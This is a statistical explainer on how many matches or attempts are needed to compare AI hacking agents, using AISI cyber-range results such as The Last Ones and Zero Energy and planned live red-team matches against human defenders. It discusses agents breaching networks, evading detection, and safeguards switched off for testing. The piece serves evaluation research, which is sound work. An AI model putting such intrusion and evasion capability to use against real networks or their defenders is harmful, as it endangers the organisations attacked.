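# Sample size and statistical power in tests of AI intrusion against live defenders

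## What a live match measures and what statistical power means

Organisations test the security of their computer networks by authorising a group of people, called a red team, to try to break in. The network's defenders, called the blue team, try to notice the intrusion and stop it. The attacker can now also be an AI agent, a program built on a large language model that plans an attack, runs commands, reads the results and picks its next step with little or no human help. A company may want to know whether such an agent tests its network as well as the human red team it already pays. A government may want to know whether this year's model is a more dangerous intruder than last year's.

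Counting successes can show whether one agent is better than another only if there are enough attempts. Each contest against human defenders takes a skilled team hours, and the result depends on who is defending, on the network and on luck. An agent that wins three contests out of five may be no better than one that wins two. Testers can work out beforehand how many contests a fair comparison needs by using power calculations, which medical researchers use to set the size of clinical trials.

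### A match and the people in it

A match is one attempt by one attacker against one defended network, within fixed rules and a time limit. The organisers design the scenario, which consists of the network, its weaknesses, the attacker's starting point and the goal. During the match the defenders, called the blue team, watch logs and alerts and can respond by cutting off a machine, resetting a stolen password or blocking an address. Locked Shields, an annual exercise run from Tallinn by NATO's cyber defence centre, gives an idea of the effort involved. Before the sixteenth exercise, Computer Weekly reported that it unites blue teams from across the alliance's 32 member states, and that the SANS Institute, a training body, was preparing a working power-generation system for them to defend.

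Most published tests of AI attackers are much simpler than a live match. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that in a capture-the-flag challenge, the attacker connects to a vulnerable server and searches for a hidden string of text. A cyber range is a simulated network of many machines, laid out like the systems of a real organisation. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has moved from challenges to ranges.

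Nobody monitors an undefended range, so an agent can guess passwords ten thousand times, crash a service, and return an hour later to find everything as it left it. Its mistakes waste only time and computing. Against a blue team, the same activity could end the attack within minutes, and a stolen password may stop working within an hour. Ghanem said that an agent's ability to avoid a monitoring system is probably the first thing he would want to check, and that capture-the-flag challenges with good defensive monitoring are very hard to find.

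Defenders also make results less repeatable, so a single match against one team provides little information about the attacker. According to SimSpace's *The State of Agentic Cybersecurity* (2026), a single organisation's performance can vary by roughly 10 to 25 percentage points between events, depending on the scenario, how the tools are set up and how well the team knows them. SimSpace sells cyber ranges and the data are its own, so the figures are a rough guide at best. Results also vary for human red teams. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency described two engagements with very different results (Geller, 2026, *CISA identifies security hurdles that led to very different results*).

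### Breach rate and evasion rate

The breach rate is the share of matches in which the attacker reaches a goal the organisers set in advance. The evasion rate is the share of intrusions the defenders do not detect within a stated time. An attacker can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, a fast, noisy intruder may reach the database but set off alarms on the way, while a cautious one may go undetected for two days but run out of time before reaching it.

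Both rates depend heavily on the rules, including the goal set for the attacker. AISI's range The Last Ones, which has no defenders, simulates an attack on a corporate network. The attack has 32 steps in 9 milestones, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), and ends with the theft of data from a protected internal database. In April 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole chain in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. If AISI had set the goal at an earlier milestone, the success rate for the same ten attempts would have been at least 30%, and probably much higher.

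The time limit can change how two attackers rank as well as their success rates. On Zero Energy, a harder AISI range, OpenAI's models GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra both succeeded in every completed run. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives a median time of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. Under a 24-hour limit, at least half of GPT-6 Astra's successful runs would have failed, while at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's would still have succeeded. A cap on computing has much the same effect. AISI allowed 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt on The Last Ones, and expects that a larger budget would have brought further progress.

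Starting access matters just as much, and organisers do not always control it. AISI placed the models outside Zero Energy's protected systems, with a connection to the network but no login details for it. Zorz reports that a misconfigured router then let them forge connections that seemed to come from inside and reach protected services without first compromising the outer machines. In 2025 Ghanem said that AISI's ranges assumed the attacker already had initial access. A success rate from such a range leaves out the work of getting in, so it is not comparable to the rate of a red team that started from the open internet.

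The detection window is the most important rule for measuring evasion. SimSpace reports that 24% of organisations put their average time to detect an intrusion at under an hour, and 41% at one to six hours. If a blue team spots 5 of 20 intrusions in the first hour and a total of 14 within six hours, the evasion rate is 75% with a one-hour window and 30% with a six-hour window. The denominator also needs care, because defenders have nothing to detect if the attacker never gets in.

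A rate is close to meaningless without its scenario and time limit. When a trial compares two attackers, both arms (an arm is all the matches one attacker plays) need the same goal, time limit and starting point, and blue teams of similar skill.

### Why evaluators ask for live defenders

The main reason to test against live defenders is that undefended tests have become too easy. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) returned to capture-the-flag challenges that most human participants had failed in an earlier study by RAND, the American research organisation. Those participants had eight hours and the help of 2025 chatbots. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Sperisen and colleagues concluded that evaluations should include active defenders who can detect and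 counter an attack. They also noted that such tests are much more complex and expensive to build, and that their results depend on the defenders' skill.

AISI had reached a similar view in April. Its ranges had no active defenders and did not penalise models for actions that would set off security alerts, so AISI was unable to say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. It added that environments without defences would soon stop distinguishing between the most capable models. If two agents finish a range every time, their measured success rates are identical, and running more attempts will not show which is more capable.

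Zero Energy was partly defended. It had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route to compromise, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). It also ran automated protection on its machines, but it had no security team, and no person or AI responded to incidents.

Few published comparisons test AI attackers against live human defenders. In October 2025, *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) said that few evaluations combine adversarial pressure with a requirement that defenders keep their services running. Two months later, *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) noted that nobody had yet comprehensively evaluated capable agents in real production environments. Exercises have since begun to include AI. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ вышел на киберполигон. На Standoff у хакеров появились цифровые напарники*,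 reported that defenders at Standoff, a Russian event, spent eight hours trying to work out who was behind the attacks and how dangerous the new opponent was. In November, NATO's Crossed Swords brought AI agents into its training for offensive operations, according to Kovacs (2026) in *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training*. An exercise can show that an attack is possible, but showing that one attacker is better than another requires two arms with enough matches in each.

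### False positives, false negatives and power

Suppose that, over an unlimited number of matches, attacker A would breach 30% of the defended networks it met and attacker B would breach 60%. Testers don't know these true rates, so they have to judge from a limited number of matches whether the attackers differ.

A trial can produce a false positive, finding that the attackers differ when their true rates are the same, or a false negative, failing to find a difference that exists. The significance level is the risk of a false positive that the planners accept, and statistical power is the probability that the trial finds a difference of a given size when that difference exists. *Statistical primer* (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2018) lists the conventional choices as a significance level of 5% or 1% and power of 80% or 90%. At 80% power, one trial in five would miss a real difference of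 the given size. These conventions come from medicine, and a trial with more at stake can set stricter ones.

If two attackers each play 42 matches and both have a true breach rate of 45%, their measured rates will still rarely be the same. By the bell-curve approximation, chance would produce a gap of about 21 percentage points or more, in either direction, in 5% of such trials. A measured difference is therefore statistically significant at the 5% level only if it is larger than about 21 points.

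If the true rates are 30% and 60%, as before, measured gaps will scatter around 30 points with a standard deviation (a typical distance from the centre) of about 10. Some will fall below the bar of 21 by chance, but about 80% will clear it, and this percentage is the trial's power. With only 20 matches per arm, the bar rises to about 31 points because small samples scatter more. Power then drops to about 48%, so the trial would miss a doubling of the breach rate slightly more often than it would detect it.

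In a small trial, a finding of "no significant difference" is weak evidence that there is no difference. RAND's earlier study found that AI help gave its human participants a statistically insignificant improvement. We can't tell from that wording alone whether the help was useless or the study had too few participants to detect a benefit.

A confidence interval is more informative than a significance verdict alone, because it gives the range of differences that fit the data. If A breaches 13 of 42 networks and B breaches 25 of 42, the measured gap is 29 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 8 to 49 points. The interval excludes zero, so the difference is significant at the 5% level, but 84 matches are too few to tell whether B's advantage is slight or very large. The "95%" describes the method. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) explain in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM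 Evals* that if one repeated the sampling many times, 95% of the intervals would contain the true value.

Bowyer and colleagues also simulated AI tests with 100 results each. Nominal 95% confidence intervals based on the bell curve contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and the approximation does worse on smaller tests. It is good enough for a first estimate of how many matches to play, but analyzing a small finished trial calls for better methods.

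### The sample-size formula

The standard formula for comparing two independent proportions, which Hickey and colleagues give, turns the argument about the bar into a number of matches:

n = [ zα × √(2m(1 − m)) + zβ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of matches in each arm, p₁ and p₂ are the true breach rates the planners assume, and m is the average of the two. The value of zα depends on the significance level and is 1.96 for 5%, because 5% of a bell curve lies more than 1.96 standard deviations from the centre, half on each side. The value of zβ depends on the power and is 0.842 for 80%, because 80% of a bell curve lies above a point 0.842 standard deviations below its centre.

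The square roots measure how much the gap between the attackers' measured breach rates varies by chance. The product p(1 − p) is largest when a breach is as likely as not and zero when the result is certain. The first root applies if the attackers are equally good, and it sets the threshold the measured gap must exceed to count as significant. The second applies if they differ as assumed, and it sets how far above that threshold the true gap must be. Dividing each root by √n gives the standard deviation of the measured gap for n matches per arm. The formula finds the n at which 1.96 times the first standard deviation plus 0.842 times the second equals the true gap.

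For 30% against 60%, m is 0.45. The first root is √(2 × 0.45 × 0.55) = √0.495, or 0.704, and 1.96 times that is 1.379. The second is √(0.3 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = √0.45, or 0.671, and 0.842 times that is 0.565. The sum is 1.944, and its square is 3.778. Dividing that by the square of the gap, 0.3² = 0.09, gives 41.98, so the trial needs about 42 matches per arm.

The table shows results from the same formula for other pairs of rates, at 5% significance and 80% power. The z-values are carried to more decimal places, and each result is rounded up.

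| True breach rates | Gap | Matches per arm | Matches in both arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 80% | 60 points | 10 | 20 |
| 20% and 60% | 40 points | 23 | 46 |
| 30% and 60% | 30 points | 42 | 84 |
| 30% and 50% | 20 points | 93 | 186 |
| 50% and 60% | 10 points | 388 | 776 |

The formula divides by the square of the gap, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of matches needed, from 23 per arm to 93, then to 388. If each match lasts eight hours, as long as the defenders at Standoff spent on their investigation, the trial of 30% against 60% takes 672 hours of a blue team's time. Separating 50% from 60% takes more than 6,200. A gap of a given size takes fewer matches when breaches are rare, because the results vary less, but a small gap still takes many. *Outcome measurements in orthopedic*, a guide for surgeons, uses the same formula to plan a comparison of 5% with 10% and gets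 433 patients per arm. The same 5-point gap between 50% and 55% would take about 1,565.

These numbers are slightly too low for a trial analyzed with an exact test, which computes probabilities directly from the possible counts and does not assume a bell curve. Fisher's exact test is the usual choice for comparing two breach rates. It limits false positives more strictly, which reduces its power. A common correction raises the 42 matches per arm to about 49, and the 10 to about 13.

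The formula also assumes that matches are independent, meaning that the result of one does not help predict the result of the next. Repeated matches against the same blue team break that assumption and increase the number of matches needed.

### Choosing the difference to plan for

The rest of the table depends on the gap in its second column. Hickey and colleagues call this gap the minimal clinically relevant difference and say that a statistician cannot decide it. In tests of attackers, it is the smallest difference of interest, meaning the smallest gap in breach rates that would change a decision. Suppose a developer would add safeguards before release if a new agent's breach rate was at least 20 percentage points higher than the old one's, and would do nothing about a smaller rise. If the old agent breaches 30% of networks, the developer needs 93 matches per arm. A trial with 42 matches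 per arm would cost less, but it would often miss a 20-point rise.

*DELTA2 guidance on choosing the target difference* (Cook, Julious and colleagues, 2018) advises against relying on a pilot to decide what gap to plan for, because pilots are typically too small to show what difference is realistic. If A and B, with true rates of 30% and 60%, each get a pilot of five matches, about one such pilot in four will show a gap of 60 points or more, for instance one breach against four. Planners who believed that result would take 10 matches per arm from the table. Against the true gap of 30 points, their trial would have a power of about 26%, so it would most likely find no significant difference and leave them with the false impression that the pilot had been a fluke.

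Cook and colleagues allow a target larger than the smallest important difference if the larger one is realistic, or if only a larger one would change practice. They object to basing the target on convenience or the research budget, a practice they found to be common in published trials.

A pilot is still useful for estimating other inputs, such as the baseline attacker's breach rate, although that rate changes the required sample size only modestly. Detecting a gap of 20 points takes 82 matches per arm if the weaker attacker breaches 20% of networks, 93 if it breaches 30% and 97 if it breaches 40%.

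## The Last Ones: comparing AI agents on ten attempts each

AISI's range The Last Ones is about the easiest place to compare two AI attackers, because nobody defends it. AISI has since described it as a small, weakly defended company network and moved on to harder ranges. The network has about 20 machines in four subnets (separate sections), and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* explains that the agent starts inside the network without login details. It must find weaknesses, steal passwords and move from machine to machine to reach the database.

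In The Last Ones, the network is the same each time and no defender responds, so nearly all the variation between attempts comes from the agent. If ten attempts per agent aren't enough to tell two agents apart here, ten matches per agent against live teams are even less likely to be enough.

### The published counts

Later in April 2026, after Mythos Preview's 3 of 10, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* noted that it was only the second model to finish the range. Anthropic then gave AISI a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, meaning a version of the same model saved later in its development. It succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

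The same post puts GPT-5.5 at 3 of 10 and doesn't explain the change from 2. In July, *GPT-5.6*, OpenAI's safety document for its next model, again reported 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5, and 7 of 10 for the new GPT-5.6 Sol. A difference of one success means very little. If GPT-5.5's true success rate were 25%, two separate sets of ten attempts would give different counts about four times out of five.

Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) cited scores of 2 of 10 and 3 of 10 in reporting that GPT-5.5 was "nearly as good" as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting software bugs. AISI treated the rise from 3 of 10 to 6 of 10 as a sign that a later version of a model can be notably more capable. Both conclusions may be right, but ten attempts per model give them little support.

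### Fisher's exact test on 3 of 10 against 6 of 10

Fisher's exact test starts from the assumption that the two versions of Mythos Preview are equally good. Together they succeeded in 9 of 20 attempts. Under that assumption, the 9 successes were equally likely to fall on any 9 of the 20 attempts. The test counts how many of the possible arrangements are at least as lopsided as the one AISI observed.

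The 9 successes could fall among the 20 attempts in 167,960 ways. In AISI's result, the older version had 3 successes in its ten attempts, which can happen in 120 ways, and the newer version had 6 in its ten, which can happen in 210 ways. That makes 120 × 210 = 25,200 arrangements. The reverse split, with 6 successes for the older version and 3 for the newer, accounts for another 25,200. The table counts every split in both directions.

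| How the 9 successes split | Arrangements | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 9 and 0 | 20 | 0.01% |
| 8 and 1 | 900 | 0.5% |
| 7 and 2 | 10,800 | 6.4% |
| 6 and 3 | 50,400 | 30.0% |
| 5 and 4 | 105,840 | 63.0% |

The two-sided p-value is the total probability of the observed split and every other split that is no more likely. The first four rows contain these splits, which account for 62,120 of the 167,960 arrangements, so p = 0.37. Two equally good agents with nine successes between them would divide them at least this unevenly 37% of the time. The result is far from significant at the 5% level, even though the newer version succeeded twice as often.

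The p-value is calculated by assuming that the versions are equally good, so it can't also be the probability that they are. The comparison behind the Axios story shows how misleading a high p-value can be. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 3 of 10. Under that assumption, no other split of the five successes is more likely, so p = 1, the highest possible value. Yet the counts are compatible with Mythos Preview's true success rate being 40 percentage points higher than GPT-5.5's, or 25 points lower.

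GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts, the most in the series. Fisher's test comparing this with GPT-5.5's 2 of 10 gives p = 0.07, which is nearly significant. AISI's later figure for GPT-5.5 is 3 of 10, and that one additional success raises the p-value to 0.18, well short of significance.

### The power of ten attempts per arm

Suppose the observed rates are exactly right, so that the two versions of Mythos Preview would succeed 30% and 60% of the time over unlimited attempts. How often would a trial with ten attempts per version detect the difference?

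The first step is to find which pairs of counts are significant. If the weaker agent fails every time, the stronger one needs at least 5 successes. If the weaker one succeeds once, the stronger one needs at least 7, because 6 gives p = 0.057. The second step is to calculate how likely each significant pair is. An agent with a true success rate of 30% fails all ten attempts 2.8% of the time, and one with a rate of 60% succeeds at least five times in 83% of trials. Multiplying the two gives 2.4%, the figure in the first row of the table.

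| Successes for the 30% agent | Successes the 60% agent needs | Probability of both |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 or more | 2.4% |
| 1 | 7 or more | 4.6% |
| 2 | 8 or more | 3.9% |
| 3 | 9 or more | 1.2% |
| 4 or 5 | 10 | 0.2% |

The probabilities add up to about 12%, which is the power of the trial, so it would miss a doubling of the success rate seven times out of eight. If the weaker agent succeeds six times or more, the difference is not statistically significant even if the other agent succeeds all ten times.

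The bell-curve formula's power estimate of about 26% for a trial of this size is too high, mostly because the formula ignores how strict Fisher's test is with small samples. Successes come in whole numbers, so the p-value moves in jumps, and the first value below 5% is often well below it. If both agents have a true success rate of 45%, Fisher's test produces a false positive in only about 1.3% of trials with ten attempts per agent, although the planners were willing to accept 5%.

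Ten attempts per arm are enough to detect very large differences. The power is about 83% if the true success rates are 15% and 85%, or if one agent never succeeds and the other succeeds 60% of the time. AISI could therefore expect to tell an agent that can't complete the range from one that usually does, but not to rank two agents that both succeed some of the time.

More attempts would be cheap here. AISI estimates that one attempt with the full budget of 100 million tokens costs roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Detecting a difference between success rates of 30% and 60% with about 80% power takes 49 attempts per arm, which would cost around $8,300 in total at that price. A newer model may cost several times as much to run, but the total would still be small compared with the cost of 98 matches against a skilled blue team.

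### Why significant results from small tests exaggerate

With ten attempts per agent, a gap of fewer than five successes is never significant, and a gap of exactly five is significant only when the counts are 0 and 5 or 5 and 10. If two agents' true success rates differ by 30 percentage points, a trial can therefore produce a significant result only if it measures a gap of at least 50 points. The measured gap in these significant results averages 64 points, more than twice the true gap.

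Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, named two ways a significant result can mislead. A Type M error, for magnitude, is an estimate whose size is far from the truth. They measure it with the exaggeration ratio, the average size of a significant estimate divided by the true difference. A Type S error, for sign, is a significant result in the wrong direction, so the worse agent appears better.

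For true rates of 30% and 60% and ten attempts each, the exaggeration ratio is about 2.1, and Type S errors are rare, at about one in 2,000 significant results. If the true rates are closer, at 45% and 55%, power falls to about 2%. Roughly 8% of significant results then favour the wrong agent, and every significant result overstates the gap at least fivefold.

These numbers fit the pattern Gelman and Carlin found for estimates that follow a bell curve. At 80% power, the exaggeration ratio is only 1.12 and sign errors almost never occur. Exaggeration becomes a problem when power is below about 50%, and sign errors when it is below about 10%. Their main example is a 2007 study of 2,972 people, which found that the most attractive parents had daughters 8 percentage points more often than other parents. Earlier research on births suggested a true difference well under one point. Even if it were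 a full point, a significant result from a study of that size would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and would overstate the difference about eightfold.

The true difference assumed in such a calculation has to come from outside the trial, for the same reason that planners shouldn't take it from a small pilot. Testers could try several plausible differences, based on how much earlier models improved between versions, instead of using the 30 points that AISI measured between the two checkpoints.

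Gelman (2016), in *More on my paper with John Carlin*, wrote that he would not typically use these tools in his own work because he prefers not to summarise results by statistical significance at all. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, found this surprising because the original article so forcefully recommends the calculations to other researchers.

The objection matters for AISI's results because the exaggeration comes from filtering out smaller gaps. If testers publish every count, the measured gaps are right on average, and AISI published 3 of 10 and 6 of 10 without a significance test. Readers can still exaggerate the gaps by remembering only the big jumps. An evaluator that announced a new risk only when a comparison reached significance would tend to overstate the gaps it announced.

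### Why bell-curve error bars fail

A common error bar is the measured rate p plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n) for n attempts. This method relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve, and ten results are too few to rely on that approximation. For GPT-5.5's 2 of 10, the formula gives a 95% interval from −5% to 45%, although a success rate can't be negative. For an agent that fails all ten attempts, p(1 − p) is zero, so the error bar has no width, even though ten failures don't prove that success is impossible.

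Bowyer and colleagues point out both faults when they argue against using the theorem for small evaluations of language models. The shortfall they found with 100 results is larger with ten. If an agent's true success rate is 30%, the "95%" interval contains that rate only 84% of the time.

They recommend the Wilson interval, which can't go below 0% or above 100% and never has zero width. It gives 11% to 60% for the first Mythos Preview result and 31% to 83% for the second. Both ranges are wide, and they overlap between 31% and 60%. But two rates can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap a little, so checking for overlap can't replace a test of the difference.

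With so few attempts, the bell curve tends to make differences between agents look significant too easily. The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol's 7 of 10 and GPT-5.5's 2 of 10 is 50 percentage points. Its bell-curve interval runs from about 12 to 88 points, which excludes zero and so suggests a significant difference, but Fisher's test gives p = 0.07. Bowyer and colleagues consider Fisher's test too conservative in small samples, so the right answer for this pair probably lies between the two results.

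### The Bayesian reading

A Bayesian analysis gives the probability that the newer version is better, which is what most readers want to know. It starts with a prior, which describes what one believed about each agent's success rate before the trial. A flat prior treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Combining the prior with the results gives a posterior, which describes what to believe afterwards.

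With a flat prior, the posterior is a beta distribution whose two parameters are the number of successes plus one and the number of failures plus one. The older version of Mythos Preview had 3 successes and 7 failures, so its posterior is Beta(4, 8), with an average of 33%. The newer version's is Beta(7, 5), with an average of 58%. To compare them, one can draw a random rate from each distribution many thousands of times. The newer version's rate is higher in about 90% of the draws.

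The same draws can be used to estimate the probability of an improvement of a given size, which a p-value doesn't provide. The probability that the newer version is better by at least 20 percentage points is about 0.6, only slightly better than even odds. For a developer who would add safeguards only after a rise of that size, this is far more relevant than the 0.9 probability that the newer version is better at all. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 13 points worse to about 60 points better.

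A probability of 0.9 sounds much stronger than a p-value of 0.37, but both come from the same twenty attempts. They differ partly because Fisher's two-sided test counts lopsided results in both directions, while the Bayesian figure concerns only one. Half of 0.37 is about 0.18, compared with the Bayesian probability of 0.10 that the newer version is no better, and the prior explains the remaining difference. A flat prior works as if each version had made two extra attempts, one successful and one not. Bowyer and colleagues cite a 1969 proof by Altham that Fisher's test matches a Bayesian analysis with very pessimistic priors. Here those priors amount to one imaginary success for the older version and one imaginary failure for the newer. With only twenty real attempts, this lowers the probability that the newer version is better from 0.90 to 0.82.

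The 0.9 figure is also easier to reach by luck than it sounds. With ten attempts per agent, any gap of three or more successes gives a probability of at least 0.9 that one agent is better. If two agents both had a true success rate of 45%, an evaluator who declared a winner at that threshold would wrongly declare one in about 26% of comparisons.

A flat prior is also a strange choice for two versions of the same model because it treats their success rates as unrelated. Someone who knows that the older version succeeds 30% of the time would hardly consider 2% and 98% equally plausible for the newer one. A prior that linked the two rates would pull the estimates together and shrink the expected gap. But developers usually expect a later version to be better, and including that expectation in the prior would raise the probability that it is.

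Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into an index and found the newer version much stronger than the early one, which had been very close to GPT-5.5. This makes the jump from 3 to 6 more likely to be real. But the index includes AISI's ranges, so using it as a prior and then adding AISI's attempts would count some of the evidence twice. Bowyer and colleagues prefer flat priors partly because choosing any other prior can be arbitrary. A sensible compromise is to publish the flat-prior result first, then show how much it changes under one or two alternative priors chosen before the trial.

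### Steps completed instead of full success

Counting only full successes loses a lot of information, because an agent that gets stuck on the last step of The Last Ones scores the same as one that gets stuck on the first. AISI reported that the first Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps over ten attempts, while Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16, also over ten attempts.

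Mythos Preview completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts and no earlier model had completed it, so Fisher's test compares 3 of 10 with 0 of 10 and gives p = 0.21. Comparing the average number of steps completed might detect a difference more easily. That test compares the gap between the averages with the variation between attempts, so if each agent's attempts end at similar points, even ten attempts per agent can show that a six-step gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

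The unit of analysis is the attempt, and there are only ten per arm. Counting the steps as separate results would be a serious mistake because they form a chain. An agent that can't get past step 12 also fails steps 13 to 32 for the same reason, so those 20 failures are really one. Wrongly treating ten attempts at 32 steps as 320 observations per model would give the gap between 22 and 16 steps a p-value below one in a million.

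AISI's chart shows the best and worst attempt at each point but not the standard deviation, which a proper test needs. Readers can work out some of the variation from the totals. An average of 22 steps over ten attempts makes 220 steps, of which the three complete attempts account for 96. The other seven averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average. Most of the six-step gap between the two averages therefore comes from the three complete attempts, which the success count already includes.

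Given those totals, the standard deviation for Mythos Preview is at least about 7 steps, the value it would have if all seven incomplete attempts had stopped at the same point. The number of attempts per arm needed for 80% power is approximately 7.85 × (s₁² + s₂²) ÷ d², where s₁ and s₂ are the two standard deviations and d is the gap in average steps. With a standard deviation of 7 for Mythos Preview and a guessed 4 for Opus 4.6, detecting a six-step gap would take about 15 attempts per arm. Distinguishing true success rates of 0% and 30% would take about 22. Under these assumptions, comparing average steps instead of success rates reduces the number of attempts needed by about a third.

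The saving is larger if neither agent ever finishes, because the success counts are then identical and can't show which is better. OpenAI's document has an example from another AISI range, Doing Life, which has antivirus software on every machine. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor GPT-5.5 solved it, but OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reached step 21 of 23 in 3 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 did so in 1 of 10. Using that step as the goal makes a comparison possible, although the evidence of a difference is weak (p = 0.58).

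A finer outcome, such as the average number of steps completed, can miss what the testers care about if the extra steps don't bring the attacker closer to it. The average weights every step equally, so an agent that always reaches step 16 ties with one that completes the attack half the time and otherwise fails at once. The second is far more dangerous to a company worried about stolen data. Agents can also be good at different parts of the chain. AISI found that, on average, the open model GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model, then stalled after step 11. AISI could not tell from such records whether an agent stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan.

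The first version of Mythos Preview was still gaining steps when it used up its budget of 100 million tokens, so some of its seven failures may have been attempts that needed more tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* reports that the newer version's average levelled off before the limit, below the full 32 steps. A larger budget might therefore narrow the gap between the two versions.

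With defenders present, steps completed would be an even poorer substitute for a breach, because an agent could complete many steps quickly but so noisily that defenders removed it before it reached the data. Time to breach is another finer-grained outcome, but it needs special treatment when some attempts never succeed. Testers need to state which outcome they will use before the first attempt. The Last Ones has 32 steps, and anyone who searches them afterwards for the one that best separates two agents has a good chance of finding a gap that is only luck.

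## Zero Energy: what twelve successes or twelve failures prove

On The Last Ones, ten attempts per agent were too few to rank agents that each succeeded some of the time. AISI's results on Zero Energy were much more one-sided. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its runs, GPT-6 Astra broke in on all 11 that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A dozen runs are plenty to show a difference between an agent that succeeded every time and one that failed every time. They give only a rough idea of how often either would succeed on Zero Energy, and very little idea of how either would do on another network.

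### The network and the conditions

Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months designing, building and securing it, with help from the security company SpecterOps. AISI wanted to test whether models could find and exploit an attack path that nobody had planted, according to its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

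The network has three separately administered parts, for corporate, management and research systems. To succeed, an agent had to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the research part's built-in administrator account. Zorz reports that AISI gave the agents this objective and nothing else.

Besides the lack of a security team, several conditions helped the attackers. AISI switched off the safeguards that limit the models' help with hacking in public use. A Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off because it worked poorly on the simulated machines, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The misconfigured router also gave the agents unintended internal access. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that they effectively started with a foothold inside the network.

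Other conditions may have made the task harder. The agents had no internet access, and a small network without real users has fewer ways in, although it also leaves less to search.

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. Twelve runs with a median length of 15.4 hours don't fit into four days one after another, so AISI must have run copies of the range in parallel. Nobody can copy a blue team this way. The median cost of a success was $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

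### Why so few runs are enough

If GPT-5.6 Sol also had 12 attempts, Fisher's exact test compares 12 of 12 with 0 of 12. The 12 successes could fall among the 24 runs in 2,704,156 ways, and only two of those ways give one agent all of them. The p-value is therefore 2 ÷ 2,704,156, or about 0.0000007 (less than one in a million).

The conclusion hardly depends on how many attempts GPT-5.6 Sol had. Even two failures against GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes would give p = 0.011.

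If one agent succeeds every time and the other never does, four runs per arm are enough for significance at the 5% level (p = 0.029). With three runs per arm, the same split gives p = 0.10. Planners can't count on a perfect split, but a trial with five runs per arm still has about 91% power if the true success rates are 95% and 5%. Its power falls to about 74% if the rates are 90% and 10%.

The success counts can't rank the two Astra models. With no failures in either arm, p = 1, but the records are compatible with either model's true success rate being roughly 25 percentage points higher than the other's. Running times are more useful here because almost every run succeeded and so has a time to compare. GPT-6.2 Astra's median time was little more than a third of GPT-6 Astra's. To test that difference properly, an analyst would rank the individual times, because the medians don't show how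 much the two sets overlap.

### Limits on the true success rate

An agent that sometimes fails can still succeed in all 12 runs of a test. If the runs are independent and the agent's true success rate is p, the probability of 12 successes is p¹². An agent that succeeds 90% of the time would have a perfect record in 28% of such tests, and one that succeeds 80% of the time would have one in about 7%.

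The exact 95% interval, which statisticians call the Clopper–Pearson interval, leaves a 2.5% chance of error at each end. Its lower limit is therefore the rate at which a perfect record has a probability of 2.5%:

p¹² = 0.025, so p = 0.025^(1/12) ≈ 0.74

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts on Zero Energy, so its true success rate could be anywhere from about 74% to 100%. For an agent that failed all 12, the range is 0% to about 26%. Even if GPT-6.2 Astra's true rate were at the bottom of its range and the other agent's were at the top, GPT-6.2 Astra would be ahead by about 47 percentage points.

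GPT-6 Astra's 11 of 11 gives a lower limit of 72%. According to Thesis9, an infrastructure fault unrelated to the attack cut short a twelfth run. If AISI had counted that run as a failure, the lower limit for 11 of 12 would be 62%. Leaving it out is reasonable, but would be much less so if the agent had crashed the range itself, since the crash would then be part of its performance. In a small trial, one such decision can move the limit by ten percentage points, so organisers should write the rule for interrupted matches before the first one starts.

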